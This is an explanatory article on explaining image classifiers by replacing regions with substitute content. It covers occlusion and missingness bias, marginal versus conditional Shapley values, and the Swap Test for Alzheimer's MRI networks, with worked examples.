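# Explaining image models by replacing regions with reference content, and how to choose the replacement

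## What replacing part of an image tests, and why blanking it can mislead

An image classifier is a program, today usually a neural network, that takes the pixel values of an image and returns a score for each class on a fixed list, such as "tumour" and "healthy", or a thousand kinds of everyday object. The network learns to connect pixels to scores from labelled examples, and what it learns is stored in millions of numerical weights that no one can read as reasons. This makes it hard to tell when a classifier gets the right answer for the wrong reasons. *Interpretability of Machine Learning Methods Applied to Neuroimaging* (Thibeau-Sutre, Collin and colleagues, 2022) describes a study in which systems for detecting COVID-19 in chest X-rays turned out to depend on the edges of the image, the diaphragm and the outline of the heart rather than on the lungs.

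Region replacement is one way to catch such a fault. An investigator replaces part of an image with other content, runs the classifier again and compares the two scores. If the score drops sharply when the image border is replaced but barely changes when the lungs are, the classifier may be relying on the border instead of the lungs.

### The basic measurement

Write x for the query image, the one whose prediction needs explaining, and f(x) for the classifier's score for one class of interest. A mask m marks the region under test, with the value 1 at every pixel inside it and 0 everywhere else. The substitute s is the content that goes into the region. Then

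effect = f(x) − f((1 − m)·x + m·s)

The multiplication is pixel by pixel, so the expression in the inner brackets is an image equal to x outside the region and to s inside it.

For example, suppose an image has four pixels with brightness from 0 (black) to 1 (white), x = (0.9, 0.8, 0.2, 0.1), and the classifier is a weighted sum with weights 0.5, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1. Then f(x) = 0.45 + 0.24 + 0.02 + 0.01 = 0.72. If the region is the first two pixels, so m = (1, 1, 0, 0), and the substitute is black, the new image is (0, 0, 0.2, 0.1). Its score is 0.03, so the effect is 0.72 − 0.03 = 0.69. A positive effect means that the original content supported the class more than the substitute does. The effect can also be negative. In *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks*, Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) found pixels in images of handwritten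 digits whose replacement raised the score of the target class.

Real networks are not weighted sums, and the effect of replacing two regions together is generally not the sum of their separate effects. Ancona and colleagues proved that, for the family of methods they compared, one number per pixel can correctly predict the effect of removing every group of pixels only if the model behaves linearly. So the effect of replacing a region depends on what else is in the image at the time.

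### Removal and insertion

The formula above works in the removal direction: it takes a region out of the query image and tests whether the prediction needs it. The insertion direction starts from a reference image r, a real image used for comparison, and places the region from the query image into it:

insertion effect = f((1 − m)·r + m·x) − f(r)

This tests whether the region is enough to move the prediction. The two directions can disagree completely. For example, suppose one photograph has a dog in region A and another dog in region B, and the "dog" score is high as long as at least one dog is visible. A second photograph shows a bicycle with a wheel in each region, and the "bicycle" score is high only when both wheels are visible. Neither the substitute nor the reference image contains dogs or wheels.

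| Content from the query image | Score for "dog" | Score for "bicycle" |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| A only | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| B only | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Neither | 0.1 | 0.1 |

Removing dog A changes the score by 0.9 − 0.9 = 0, but inserting it into the dogless image raises the score by 0.8, so the region is sufficient but not necessary. The bicycle's wheel A is necessary but not sufficient, because removing it lowers the score by 0.8 and inserting it alone does not raise the score.

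The dog case is a problem in practice because removing one region at a time would suggest that neither dog matters. Thibeau-Sutre and colleagues list this as a drawback of the standard procedure, which can miss evidence that no single patch covers. This matters particularly for brain scans, because a disease may leave traces across much of the cortex.

It is also easy to run one test and present the result as if it came from the other. *Vocabulary Aligned Explanations for Computer Vision Models* (2026) describes a method that divides an image into a grid, blacks out each square in turn and selects the one whose removal lowers a concept's score the most. It then displays that square alone, with everything else black. The square was selected because removing it lowered the score, but a reader who sees it alone may conclude that it is enough to produce a high score. One bicycle wheel would be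 selected this way and still score 0.1 by itself.

### Occlusion with a fixed colour

The simplest substitute is a block of one colour. Its use with modern networks goes back to *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013), in which Zeiler and Fergus tested whether a classifier locates the object in a photograph or relies on its surroundings. Their network had learned 1,000 classes from 1.3 million photographs. They slid a grey square across a test image and recorded the probability of the correct class and the most probable label at each position.

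In a picture of a Pomeranian with a ball, the probability of "pomeranian" dropped sharply when the square covered the dog's face, and the top label became "tennis ball" if the ball stayed in view. On a photograph of a car, the classifier was most sensitive to the wheel, although the strongest feature in a late layer responded to the lettering on the car. Zeiler and Fergus concluded that the model localises objects. They showed only three images, but the design includes a control, because the same grey square was used at every position. Over most of the dog photograph, it did not change the label. If the grey itself had caused the drop, the probability should have fallen in more places.

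That control has a limit, though. It works only if a grey square disturbs the network about equally wherever it lies.

Occlusion is appealing largely because it needs no access to the inside of the model. However, the user must choose the size of the square, and that choice affects the result. In a comparison by Ancona and colleagues, the maps concentrated on the main subject only when the patches were large. A small patch may not cover a whole pattern, while a large one may cover several at once. Blanking is still used, as in the black grid squares of 2026. Wan, Gao and colleagues (2025) also set pixels to zero when they grade explanation methods in *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition*.

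### A blanked image is unlike the training images

Photographs and scans rarely contain flat grey or black squares with sharp edges. An image with such a square is out-of-distribution, meaning unlike the images the model was trained on, so the model's output for it may not reflect its normal behaviour. The measured effect then combines the loss of the original content with the network's reaction to a strange input. Thibeau-Sutre and colleagues object that one cannot tell whether the location of the change or its nature caused the drop.

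Models can react strongly to blanked regions. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) blacked out 16×16-pixel patches of ordinary photographs and fed the results to ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network. When they removed half of each image at random, the predictions drifted towards a few unrelated classes, including "maze", "carton" and "crossword puzzle", which a grid of black squares somewhat resembles. Predictions changed quickly even when the researchers removed the least relevant patches first, which is hard to explain by lost content. With a quarter of the image removed, most of the new labels had little to do with what was still visible.

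These tests scatter many patches over the image, so they are harsher than a single sliding square. They matter because many popular explanation methods also blank many patches at once. In tissue images, blanking fewer patches may be enough to cause problems. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026), a review of methods for microscope slides, warns that filling regions with solid colours produces unrealistic tissue textures and misleading results.

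Jain and colleagues call the distortion missingness bias. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, measure it by comparing how often the model predicts each class on blanked images and on whole ones:

bias = Σ q(k) · log(q(k) / p(k))

Here p(k) is the share of whole images that the model assigns to class k, q(k) is the same share for blanked images, and the sum runs over all classes. If a two-class model classifies 50% of whole scans and 90% of blanked scans as healthy, the bias is 0.9·log(1.8) + 0.1·log(0.2), or about 0.37 with natural logarithms. The bias is 0 when each class has the same share of whole and blanked images.

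Random blanking sometimes covers the tumour itself, and "healthy" is then a fair answer to what remains, so not every shift towards "healthy" is bias. Sridhar and colleagues report that the shift persists when they leave the central patches, where the tumour most likely lies, visible. They also propose fitting a linear correction to the network's output scores, without changing the network, so that a blanked image receives the same class as the whole one. This lowers the bias on medical images, texts and tables. But the correction aims for the whole image's class even when blanking has removed the tumour, so it can reduce the average bias without showing how much a particular blanked region contributed to a particular score.

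### The blank can count as evidence

The second objection is that a blank has content of its own, which may be evidence for one of the classes. This would be true even if blanked images were like those the model was trained on.

Alzheimer's disease destroys brain tissue. On a structural MRI scan, this atrophy appears as shrunken structures and larger dark, fluid-filled spaces. Nigri, Ziviani and colleagues (2020), in *Explainable Deep CNNs for MRI-Based Diagnosis of Alzheimer's Disease*, point out that occluding part of a healthy brain also reduces the amount of tissue, and so could change the correct label of the image. Suppose a classifier gives a healthy scan an Alzheimer's probability of 0.1, and 0.6 once a black cube covers the hippocampus, a structure involved in memory that the disease damages early. The effect of −0.5 doesn't show whether the intact hippocampus was strong evidence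 of health or the hole was strong evidence of disease. If a patient's scan has a score of 0.9 and a badly shrunken hippocampus, blanking the hippocampus replaces one kind of missing tissue with another. The score may stay at 0.9, which would give the region that drove the diagnosis an effect of zero.

There is some sign of this in practice. Rieke, Eitel and colleagues (2018), in *Visualizing Convolutional Networks for MRI-based Diagnosis of Alzheimer's Disease*, trained a network on 969 scans and occluded them with a cube of 40×40×40 voxels (the three-dimensional counterpart of pixels), all set to 0. Occlusion assigned the middle temporal gyrus 12.1% of the total relevance in patients and 6.2% in healthy controls, whereas a gradient-based method assigned it 6.1% in both groups. The researchers speculated, but did not test, that the network might be confusing the cube with atrophy, which would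 raise the Alzheimer's probability in some areas. But they had rescaled each voxel to an average of 0 across the training scans, so the cube may have looked more like average tissue than a hole. Nigri and colleagues report a clearer failure, in which occlusion marked a region outside the brain as relevant on one patient's scan. Their alternative, the Swap Test, works in the insertion direction, copying patches into another person's scan.

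Blanking can also make a classifier miss disease. In an example from Sridhar and colleagues, a classifier correctly labels a whole brain scan "tumour", but switches to "healthy" when black patches cover irrelevant areas and leave the tumour fully visible. So an investigator can't correct the results with a general rule such as "blanks look like disease".

*Rethinking Global Average Pooling* (2026) tests the effect of a mask separately from the effect of removing the object beneath it. The test classifies each patch of a photograph of a garden spider in its web. The background patches are correctly classified as "spider web", both in the original and after a generative model has inpainted the spider, replacing it with new content that fits the surroundings. Placing an occlusion mask over the spider changes some background patches to "garden spider", and so does placing the same mask on the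 inpainted picture, which contains no spider. This is only one illustrated case from one class, but in it the mask alone shifted predictions towards the object it was supposed to remove.

Making the substitute more realistic therefore addresses only the first objection, because realistic content can still indicate disease, as a fluid-filled gap in the brain does.

### Maps and counterfactual images

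Replacing parts of an image can produce either an attribution map or a counterfactual image. An attribution map is a heatmap that scores each part of an image by its influence on a prediction. One way to make one is to slide a square across the image and record the effect at every position. A counterfactual image is an altered version of the query image that the model assigns to a different class. Wan and colleagues treat heatmaps and generated images as separate forms of explanation. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) reserve "attribution" for dividing a single prediction into contributions from its features, which excludes counterfactuals.

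Suppose a model has two classes and a threshold of 0.5. A replacement that lowers a score from 0.95 to 0.65 leaves a strong mark on the map but yields no counterfactual, because the class stays the same. Another that lowers a score from 0.51 to 0.49 barely registers on the map, yet it changes the class. The Pomeranian with a grey square over its face, labelled "tennis ball", meets the definition of a counterfactual image, though it is a poor one. It shows that the face mattered but doesn't show what a different face would have to look like to change the label.

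### No substitute means "absent"

Both products depend on the choice of substitute. A standard convolutional network needs a value at every pixel, so the investigator has to put something in the region. Ancona and colleagues observe that any value inserted there could also occur in a real image, so the network cannot distinguish "this is black" from "this is missing". Zero has no special status either. In their digit images, the background was −1 and the pen stroke 1, so zero was a mid-grey that belonged to neither. Jain and colleagues consider the usual fills (black, a random colour, noise, a blurred copy) and find no clear justification for using any of them to represent missing content.

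In the four-pixel image, replacing the first two pixels with black gave an effect of 0.69. Replacing them with mid-grey (0.5 in both) gives 0.72 − 0.43 = 0.29, and white gives 0.72 − 0.83 = −0.11. Only the replacement changes, but the region goes from decisive to mildly harmful. None of the three results is wrong; each compares the region with something different, so Sarpong and Commey ask researchers to report the point of comparison together with the map. Researchers could also compare the region with healthy tissue, part of an image from another class, or a set of possible contents weighted by how likely each one is.

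## Deciding which alternatives the region is compared with

Choosing a substitute means deciding what the region might have contained instead. A single alternative is often hard to defend, so many methods work with a substitute distribution, a set of possible contents with their probabilities, and average the scores over it:

effect = f(x) − E[f((1 − m)·x + m·s)], where s comes from q

E[...] is the average and q is the substitute distribution. If q always returns the same content, the formula reduces to the basic measure. Below, x_r is the content of the region and "rest" is everything outside it.

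### Four substitute distributions

With a **fixed baseline value**, q always returns one value s₀, such as black. The effect is f(x) − f(rest, s₀), where f(rest, s₀) is the score of the image with s₀ in the region. Chen, Covert and colleagues (2022) point out in *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* that a baseline can't give credit to pixels that already match it. With a black baseline, a black pupil gets an effect of zero however heavily the model relies on it. The meaning of zero can also depend on an arbitrary coding decision. In one of their examples, a linear model uses a person's height, weight and gender, each with a baseline of zero. The contribution of being male is 0 if the data code men as 0, and −10 if they code men as 1, although the person and the prediction are the same.

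The **marginal distribution**, p(x_r), covers what the region contains across the dataset, whatever surrounds it. To sample from it, an investigator picks images at random and copies the same region from each. The effect measures how much the score changes when typical content replaces the region's actual content and the surroundings stay the same. In aligned brain scans, the replacement for a hippocampus is another person's hippocampus, but in everyday photographs the replacement could be sky, fur or part of a car.

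The **conditional distribution**, p(x_r | rest), covers only content that fits the surroundings, weighted by how often it occurs with them. If the rest of a photograph shows a dog from the neck down, nearly all the substitutes for the head will be dog heads. The effect measures what the region adds to what the model could predict from the surroundings.

The **class-conditional distribution** also conditions on a class, as in p(x_r | rest, healthy) or p(x_r | rest, c′) for some other class c′. The effect is then the difference between this patient's score and the score the same patient would get if the region looked healthy. When a scan shows signs of disease everywhere else, few or no healthy scans match it outside the region, so "healthy" has to describe the tissue in the region rather than the label of the whole scan.

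The last two are closely related. By the rules of probability,

p(x_r | rest) = Σ p(c | rest) · p(x_r | rest, c)

where the sum runs over all classes c. The conditional effect is therefore a weighted average of the class-conditional effects, and each class counts according to how well it fits the surroundings. If the surroundings already point to disease, most conditional substitutes will look diseased as well, and replacing the region will change little.

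### Removal as one of three choices

The substitute distribution is only part of what defines an explanation method. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) analyses 26 explanation methods and finds that each combines three choices: how to remove part of the input, which model behaviour to measure, and how to summarise the results for each part.

The grey-square occlusion of Zeiler and Fergus replaces one region at a time with a fixed value and measures the score of one class. Changing any one of these three choices leads to another published method. Prediction Difference Analysis averages over contents that fit the bordering pixels instead of using a fixed value. CXPlain measures how much the error against the true label grows instead of the class score. RISE hides many random combinations of pixels instead of one region at a time, and rates each pixel by the average score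 of the images in which it stayed visible. Because the choices are independent, Covert and colleagues could recombine them into more than 60 further methods. When two maps disagree and their methods differ in two of the choices, nobody can tell which choice caused the disagreement.

They also argue that some familiar techniques do not fully remove a region's original content. A blurred region still depends on that content, and large, smooth objects such as mountains remain recognisable after blurring.

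Much of the debate about substitute distributions concerns one particular summary, the Shapley value, which comes from game theory, where it divides a team's earnings among its members. Applied to an image, it starts with substitutes in every region and restores the original regions one by one. The Shapley value of region i is the change in score at the moment it returns, averaged over all possible orders:

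φ(i) = average over orders of [v(regions before i, and i) − v(regions before i)]

Here v(S) is the average score when only the regions in S have their original content. A region restored last contributes exactly its removal effect. A region restored first contributes an insertion effect, except that it is inserted into an image made of substitutes instead of a reference image. The Shapley value therefore combines removal and insertion effects with the effects of restoring the region at every position in between. Calculating it exactly requires v for all 2^d subsets of d regions, so practical methods sample the orders.

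### A worked example with three regions

Suppose a scan has three regions, A, B and C, each with the value 1 if it shows a sign of disease and 0 if it looks healthy. The model's score is

f = 0.7A + 0.3B

and it ignores C. In the query image all three regions equal 1, so the score is 1. Across the dataset, A and B each show the sign in half of the scans. B is independent of the other two, but A and C tend to go together: when C = 1, A = 1 in 90% of scans.

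| Substitute | Replace A | Replace B | Replace C | Replace A and C together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy value, 0 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0 | 0.70 |
| Marginal | 0.35 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.35 |
| Conditional | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.35 |

The first row is both a fixed baseline and a class-conditional comparison, because a healthy region always equals 0 in this example. If one healthy person in ten had the sign in region A, the class-conditional effect of A would fall to 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.63, while the fixed baseline would still give 0.70.

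Under the marginal distribution, half of the substitutes for A equal 1 and change nothing, so A's effect is 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35. B's effect is 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15. Under the conditional distribution, 90% of the substitutes for A equal 1 because region C is still visible and equals 1, so A's effect falls to 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07. No visible region helps predict B, so its effect stays at 0.15. B now ranks above A, although the model gives A more than twice the weight of B in every row.

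Replacing A and C together brings the effect back to 0.35, because A can no longer be inferred from the rest of the image. In real images, the investigator rarely knows in advance which regions carry the same information. Alzheimer's disease, for example, usually shrinks the hippocampus on both sides of the brain. If someone replaces only the left hippocampus and conditions on the rest of the scan, the replacement will also be shrunken, because the right one is. The effect will then be close to zero even if the model's diagnosis depends on the left hippocampus.

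The Shapley values also differ. With marginal substitutes, A receives 0.35, B 0.15 and C nothing. With conditional substitutes, A receives 0.21, B 0.15 and C 0.14, so C, which the model doesn't use, gets almost as much credit as B, which it does. Restoring C before A raises the expected score by 0.28, because a sign in C makes a sign in A more likely. Restoring C after A adds nothing, so C's average contribution is 0.14, and A receives 0.14 less than it does with marginal substitutes.

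### Averaging over several substitutes

A single draw from a distribution can be far from its average. Each marginal substitute for A produces an effect of either 0 or 0.70, while the average is 0.35. With K independent draws, the standard error of the average is 0.35/√K, or 0.07 for 25 draws. The average takes more draws to estimate when the substitutes that change the output are rare. Under the conditional distribution, only one substitute for A in ten makes any difference, so there is a 35% chance that ten draws will all equal 1 and make A look irrelevant. Reporting the spread of the effects also helps, because an average of 0.35 could mean a moderate change every time or a large change half of the time.

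The average has to be taken over the model's scores, not over the images. Suppose a region is entirely black or entirely white, equally often, and the model's score is 0.9 in both cases but 0.1 if the region is grey. The average score is 0.9, but the average image has a grey region, so its score is 0.1. Inserting the mean colour therefore differs from averaging over substitutes. Covert and colleagues note that it approximates the conditional average only if the features are independent and the model is linear, which is rarely true of the models people want to explain.

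In their 2022 survey, Chen and colleagues show that marginal Shapley values are the average of the Shapley values for many separate baselines, each a real example from the dataset. Choosing baselines at random works well when many are used. When only a few are used, they recommend clustering the data first so that the baselines cover its whole range.

The marginal effect also depends on which dataset supplies the substitutes. If only 10% of the scans had a sign in A, A's marginal effect would be 0.63 instead of 0.35, and if 90% did, it would be 0.07. The survey treats the reference set as part of the question. If the baselines come only from older men, an attribution explains why one older man's predicted risk of death differs from that of other older men. A class-conditional comparison applies the same idea to the content of a region.

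### The case for breaking correlations

Marginal substitutes are chosen without regard to the rest of the image, so they break the region's correlation with it. The designers of SHAP, a widely used software package for Shapley values, defined removal with the conditional distribution but computed the marginal version because it was easier. In response, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) argue in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* that breaking the correlation is correct, and that removal should be defined with the marginal distribution.

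They start from the premise that the thing being explained is a program, whose inputs cause its output regardless of what causes what in the patient. A tumour may cause swelling in the tissue around it, but in the computer both are sets of numbers, and an investigator can change one without changing the other.

From this they infer that removal should work like an experiment. Observing a sign in C changes what one should expect in A, because the two have a common cause. Setting C to 1 by hand leaves A as it was. In the notation of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, where "do" marks values that someone sets by hand,

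E[f | do(kept regions = their original values)] = E[f(kept regions, removed regions)]

and the removed regions on the right follow their ordinary joint distribution, without conditioning on the kept ones. Correlations among the removed regions survive.

The argument also relies on the principle, which many people find obvious, that an input the function never uses should get no credit. Janzing and colleagues consider the function f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ with two binary inputs that are always equal. When both are 1, conditional Shapley values give each input 0.25, even though the function never uses x₂. Marginal values give 0.5 to x₁ and nothing to x₂.

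In experiments with linear models, marginal Shapley values came closer to the true contributions than conditional ones. But the true contribution of an input was defined as its coefficient times its distance from the mean, which is the marginal Shapley value for a linear model. The experiments therefore show that the software recovers the values given by this definition, but they can't show that the definition is right.

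The principle about unused inputs also matters less when an investigator removes only one region at a time, because removing x₂ then has no effect under the conditional either. But removing x₁ also has no effect, since its value can be inferred from x₂, so the only input the program uses looks irrelevant. The main risk for single-region maps is therefore that conditional substitutes hide a region that matters.

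### The case for staying near real data

*Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues, 2020) defends the conditional distribution. The data manifold is the set of inputs that could plausibly occur, a tiny part of all possible combinations of pixel values. In the paper's example, keeping some pixels of a handwritten digit and filling the others from random digits produces an input outside this set, a scatter of fragments that nobody would write.

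Janzing and colleagues want an experiment on the program, but Frye and colleagues reply that an experiment with wildly unrealistic inputs is a poor one. Their main premise is that a model's output on such inputs is uncontrolled, the same objection already raised against blank squares. Using real content only partly answers this objection, because a patch from another image has natural texture but may not belong where it is placed.

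They support this with a test in which they know the right answer. They generated 10,000 data points with 20 features each. In a normal point, the features are all near 0 or all near 1. In the 1% of points that are outliers, the first five features are near the opposite value from the rest. A model learned to detect the outliers with 100% accuracy, and an explanation counted as correct if those five features received the five largest Shapley values. Marginal explanations failed a quarter of the time with minimal noise and two thirds at the highest noise level. Conditional explanations failed far less often.

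The failures occur because splicing a point near 0 with one near 1 creates a new outlier. The model is right to flag this mixed point as abnormal, so this is not quite the uncontrolled behaviour that Frye and colleagues describe. The error came from using the marginal, which meant comparing an abnormal point with other abnormal points created by the splicing. A detector of abnormal scans could fail in the same way if the substitutes came from people with very different anatomy.

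Frye and colleagues also hold that two models that behave the same on real data should receive the same explanation. Suppose A and C always matched in real scans. The models 0.7A + 0.3B and 0.7C + 0.3B would then give every real scan the same score, but marginal replacement would credit A in the first model and C in the second.

Someone could exploit this to hide discrimination. Frye and colleagues trained a network on US census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, then trained it further, penalizing any change in output when they switched the person's recorded sex. The new network made the same predictions for 98.5% of the data, with the same accuracy. The marginal Shapley value for sex dropped to zero, while the conditional values for the two networks were similar.

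A defender of marginal replacement can answer that zero is correct for the second network, since switching the recorded sex no longer changes its output. The two versions of the scan model would also give different outputs at a hospital where A and C no longer matched, so it would matter which one the hospital had installed. But that zero would badly mislead an auditor who wants to know whether predictions still vary with sex, either directly or through other inputs.

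Covert and colleagues arrive at the conditional distribution by a different argument. They read a classifier's score as an estimate of the probability of a class given the whole image. When part of the image is missing, the only estimate consistent with the rules of probability, the model and the data distribution is the average score over the conditional distribution. With A missing from the three-region scan, that average is 0.9 × 1.0 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.93. A fixed baseline follows the same rules only if every image has that value in the removed region, and marginal replacement does so only if the removed and kept parts are independent. The argument depends on reading the score as a belief about the patient, and Covert and colleagues accept that other kinds of removal may be preferable for someone who wants to know how the model calculates its score.

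The conditional distribution is also hard to use in practice because it is unknown. The 2022 survey gives the example of a person who is 5.879 feet tall, since a dataset may contain nobody else of that height. The problem is far worse for images, because no two photographs share the same surroundings pixel for pixel. Investigators can train a generative model to produce plausible contents, or train a second network, called a surrogate, to predict the original model's score from an image with parts missing, which requires no substitute content.

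Frye and colleagues compared these options on handwritten digits by measuring how well each predicted the full image's score from part of the image. The mean squared error was 0.0448 for marginal splicing, 0.0257 for a generative model and 0.0121 for a surrogate. The conditional average minimises this error by definition, so the figures show how well each method approximates it, not whether it is the right target. According to the survey, generative models and surrogates are the most promising options, but their accuracy is hard to check on real data.

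### True to the model or true to the data

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that whether marginal or conditional values are better depends on the purpose of the explanation. Marginal values describe a particular model, while conditional values also describe the correlations in the data.

Their example for the marginal is a bank that refuses a loan. The applicant wants to know what would change the model's decision, so credit for a feature the model does not use is useless. The researchers trained a model on real loans, ranked each applicant's features by Shapley value and reset up to ten of them to the average, one after another. The predicted risk of default fell much faster with the marginal ranking. This was nearly inevitable because the model was linear on the scale they measured, which makes a feature's marginal value exactly equal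 to the change from resetting it.

The example for conditional values used the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and a simulated drug response that depended on 40 of them. A biologist in this position cares about the genes, not about one particular model. The model was a type of regression that tends to use only one gene from a correlated group. Conditional values spread the credit across the group and recovered more of the 40 genes than marginal values did. However, marginal values did about as well with a regression that spreads its weights across correlated genes. Fitting that regression took seconds, while estimating the conditional values took six hours.

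Conditional values can credit a feature that the model does not use, which can be a fault or a benefit. In a third experiment, a model predicted deaths within five years from four features, which did not include body mass index. Conditional values still gave body mass index credit because it correlates with features that the model did use, such as waist circumference. That credit is wrong as a description of the model's formula, but an auditor needs it when the omitted feature is a protected characteristic.

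Other researchers have looked for a position between the two. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) proposes following the causal relations among features, so that changing a cause also changes its effects. If a tumour causes swelling nearby, replacing the tumour should alter the swelling, but replacing the swelling should not alter the tumour. According to the 2022 survey, however, such causal knowledge is missing in the vast majority of applications. *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) instead splits the Shapley value in a way that unites the marginal and conditional versions. In the three-region example, reporting both versions would show the 0.14 that moves from A to C because of their correlation.

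*A Comparative Study of Methods for Estimating Conditional Shapley Values* (2023) calls the debate ongoing, and Sarpong and Commey (2026) write that how an absent feature is defined is often the most consequential choice in Shapley-based attribution. The two versions are certain to agree only when the features are independent, which neighbouring parts of an image almost never are.

Breaking the correlation between a region and the rest of the image exposes that region's influence, but it also makes the resulting image unusual. Class-conditional substitutes have the same problem. For example, a healthy left hippocampus beside a shrunken right one reveals whether the model relies on the left side, but few patients have such a brain. The investigator can first decide which question the explanation should answer, then choose the replacement distribution that fits it.

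| Question | Substitute distribution |
|---|---|
| How would the score change if the region had this exact value? | Fixed baseline value |
| How strongly does the model respond to this content compared with typical content, whatever surrounds it? | Marginal, p(x_r) |
| What does the region add to what the surroundings already reveal? | Conditional, p(x_r \| rest) |
| How much does the score depend on this region looking diseased instead of healthy? | Class-conditional, p(x_r \| rest, healthy) |
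| Which regions make the model choose this class over class c′? | Class-conditional, p(x_r \| rest, c′) |

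## Exchanging patches with a healthy or diseased brain scan

Taking a region from a healthy person's scan is the most direct way to see how that region might look in a healthy person. This requires registration, in which software aligns the scans so that the same anatomy lies at roughly the same coordinates. A cube around the left hippocampus in one scan then covers most of the left hippocampus in another, so an investigator can swap the two cubes without blanking anything.

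Nigri and colleagues proposed the Swap Test as an alternative to occlusion for explaining networks that classify MRI scans as "Alzheimer's disease" or "cognitively normal". The test copies cubes from an Alzheimer's patient's scan into a healthy person's scan and checks whether the network's predicted probability of Alzheimer's rises.

### The Swap Test step by step

Every scan first goes through four preparatory steps:

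1. Skull stripping removes everything except the brain.
2. Intensity scaling brings the voxel values of all scans into one range. The same tissue can differ in brightness even between two scans of one person on one machine. The limits are the 0.2nd and 99.8th percentiles, so a few extreme voxels don't set the scale.
3. Affine registration aligns the scan with MNI152, a standard brain atlas. It can shift, rotate, rescale and shear the whole brain, but it can't bend individual parts.
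4. Cropping keeps the central 100×100×100 voxels, an area that the disease affects and that Nigri and colleagues selected with a radiologist's help.

For a patient's scan x, the test then picks a healthy reference scan r at random from those that the network classifies correctly. It copies a cube 20 voxels wide from x to the same position in r and records the Alzheimer's probability. It does this for every cube, repeats the process with other references and averages the results:

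H(i) = (1/K) · Σ f((1 − mᵢ)·rₖ + mᵢ·x)

Here mᵢ marks cube i, rₖ is the k-th reference, and K is the number of references (five in the experiments). If the cubes don't overlap, there are 125, so one map takes 625 runs of the network. Subtracting each reference's own score would make H the average effect of inserting a cube, but it would lower every value by the same amount and leave the pattern unchanged. For a healthy person's scan, the references are patients, and a low value means that inserting the cube into a patient's scan lowers the network's disease score.

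The test inserts patches from a patient's scan into a healthy one, so it can detect evidence that appears in more than one place, like the two dogs in the earlier photograph. Suppose a network gives a probability of 0.9 if at least one hippocampus looks shrunken and 0.1 if neither does. If both of a patient's hippocampi look shrunken, copying the left one into a healthy scan raises the score from 0.1 to 0.9, while replacing it with healthy tissue in the patient's own scan leaves the score at 0.9. But if a network responds only when several distant regions have shrunk together, no single cube can raise a healthy scan's score, so the map will be flat even for a patient with widespread atrophy.

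### Continuity and selectivity

Nigri and colleagues compared the Swap Test with occlusion on four networks, two that process the scan as a volume (3D) and two that treat it as a stack of slices (2D+C). No one knows the correct map for a real patient, so they graded the maps on two properties they expected of a good explanation and averaged the results over 50 scans. Lower values are better for both.

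| Network | Continuity, Swap Test | Continuity, occlusion | Selectivity, Swap Test | Selectivity, occlusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet 2D+C | 16.9 | 30.4 | −0.62 | −0.06 |
| VGG16 2D+C | 17.4 | 24.9 | −0.64 | 0.22 |
| AlexNet 3D | 16.0 | 37.9 | −0.36 | 0.22 |
| VGG16 3D | 15.5 | 41.9 | −0.49 | 0.04 |

Continuity means that similar images should have similar heatmaps. The researchers altered a scan slightly, made a second heatmap and measured its distance from the first. For comparison, heatmaps of different scans were 30.6 apart on average. The Swap Test's distances were well below 30.6 on all four networks, while occlusion's were close to or above it on three.

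This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the distance depends on the scale of the heatmaps. If a method halved every value in its maps, its distances would halve too, and a method that returned the same map for every scan would get a perfect 0. Swap Test maps may be closer together because they are flatter. One cube of diseased tissue might barely change the score of a healthy brain, and averaging over five references smooths out some of the variation. On VGG16 3D, occlusion maps of nearly identical scans were further apart than the benchmark for different scans, which suggests that one benchmark doesn't suit both methods. Dividing each method's distance by the typical distance between its own maps of different scans would be fairer.

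The definition of continuity is also unclear. The printed formula is

max ‖C(x) − C(x′)‖₁ / ‖x − x′‖₂

where C(x) is the heatmap of scan x, and x′ is the altered scan. This divides the difference between the heatmaps by the difference between the scans. The benchmark of 30.6 is a plain distance between heatmaps, so it is comparable only if the reported values leave out the division.

An explanation method is selective if removing the regions it rates most relevant changes the prediction the most. To measure this, the researchers reversed both methods. The reversed Swap Test copies everything except the cube into the reference, which produces the patient's scan with one healthy cube in it. Reversed occlusion blanks everything except the cube. If a region matters, its values in the normal and reversed maps should lie at opposite ends of the scale. The researchers therefore scored selectivity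 as the correlation between the two maps, where −1 is the best result.

Selectivity avoids the main problem with continuity because a correlation doesn't depend on scale. However, each method is scored using its own substitute, and the reversed images are very different. A cube fills 0.8% of the crop, so the network receives a real brain with 0.8% foreign tissue in the reversed Swap Test, but an image that is 99.2% blank in reversed occlusion. Its output for a mostly blank image probably means little, so occlusion was likely to score badly on selectivity even if its ordinary maps were accurate.

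A weak correlation doesn't prove that a map is wrong, either. If the score were a plain sum of contributions from separate regions, the correlation would be exactly −1, because a cube that raised the reference's score by d when inserted would lower the patient's score by d when replaced with healthy tissue. The correlation moves towards zero when regions interact, as the two hippocampi do in the example above. Selectivity for the Swap Test therefore measures how well the insertion and removal directions agree. Even at −0.64, one map accounts for only about 41% of the variation in the other, so readers would learn more from seeing both maps than from the correlation.

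In their 2022 review, Thibeau-Sutre and colleagues warn that metrics of this kind vary with the type of perturbation. They also cite Tomsett and colleagues, who tested several metrics for explanation maps and found them unreliable.

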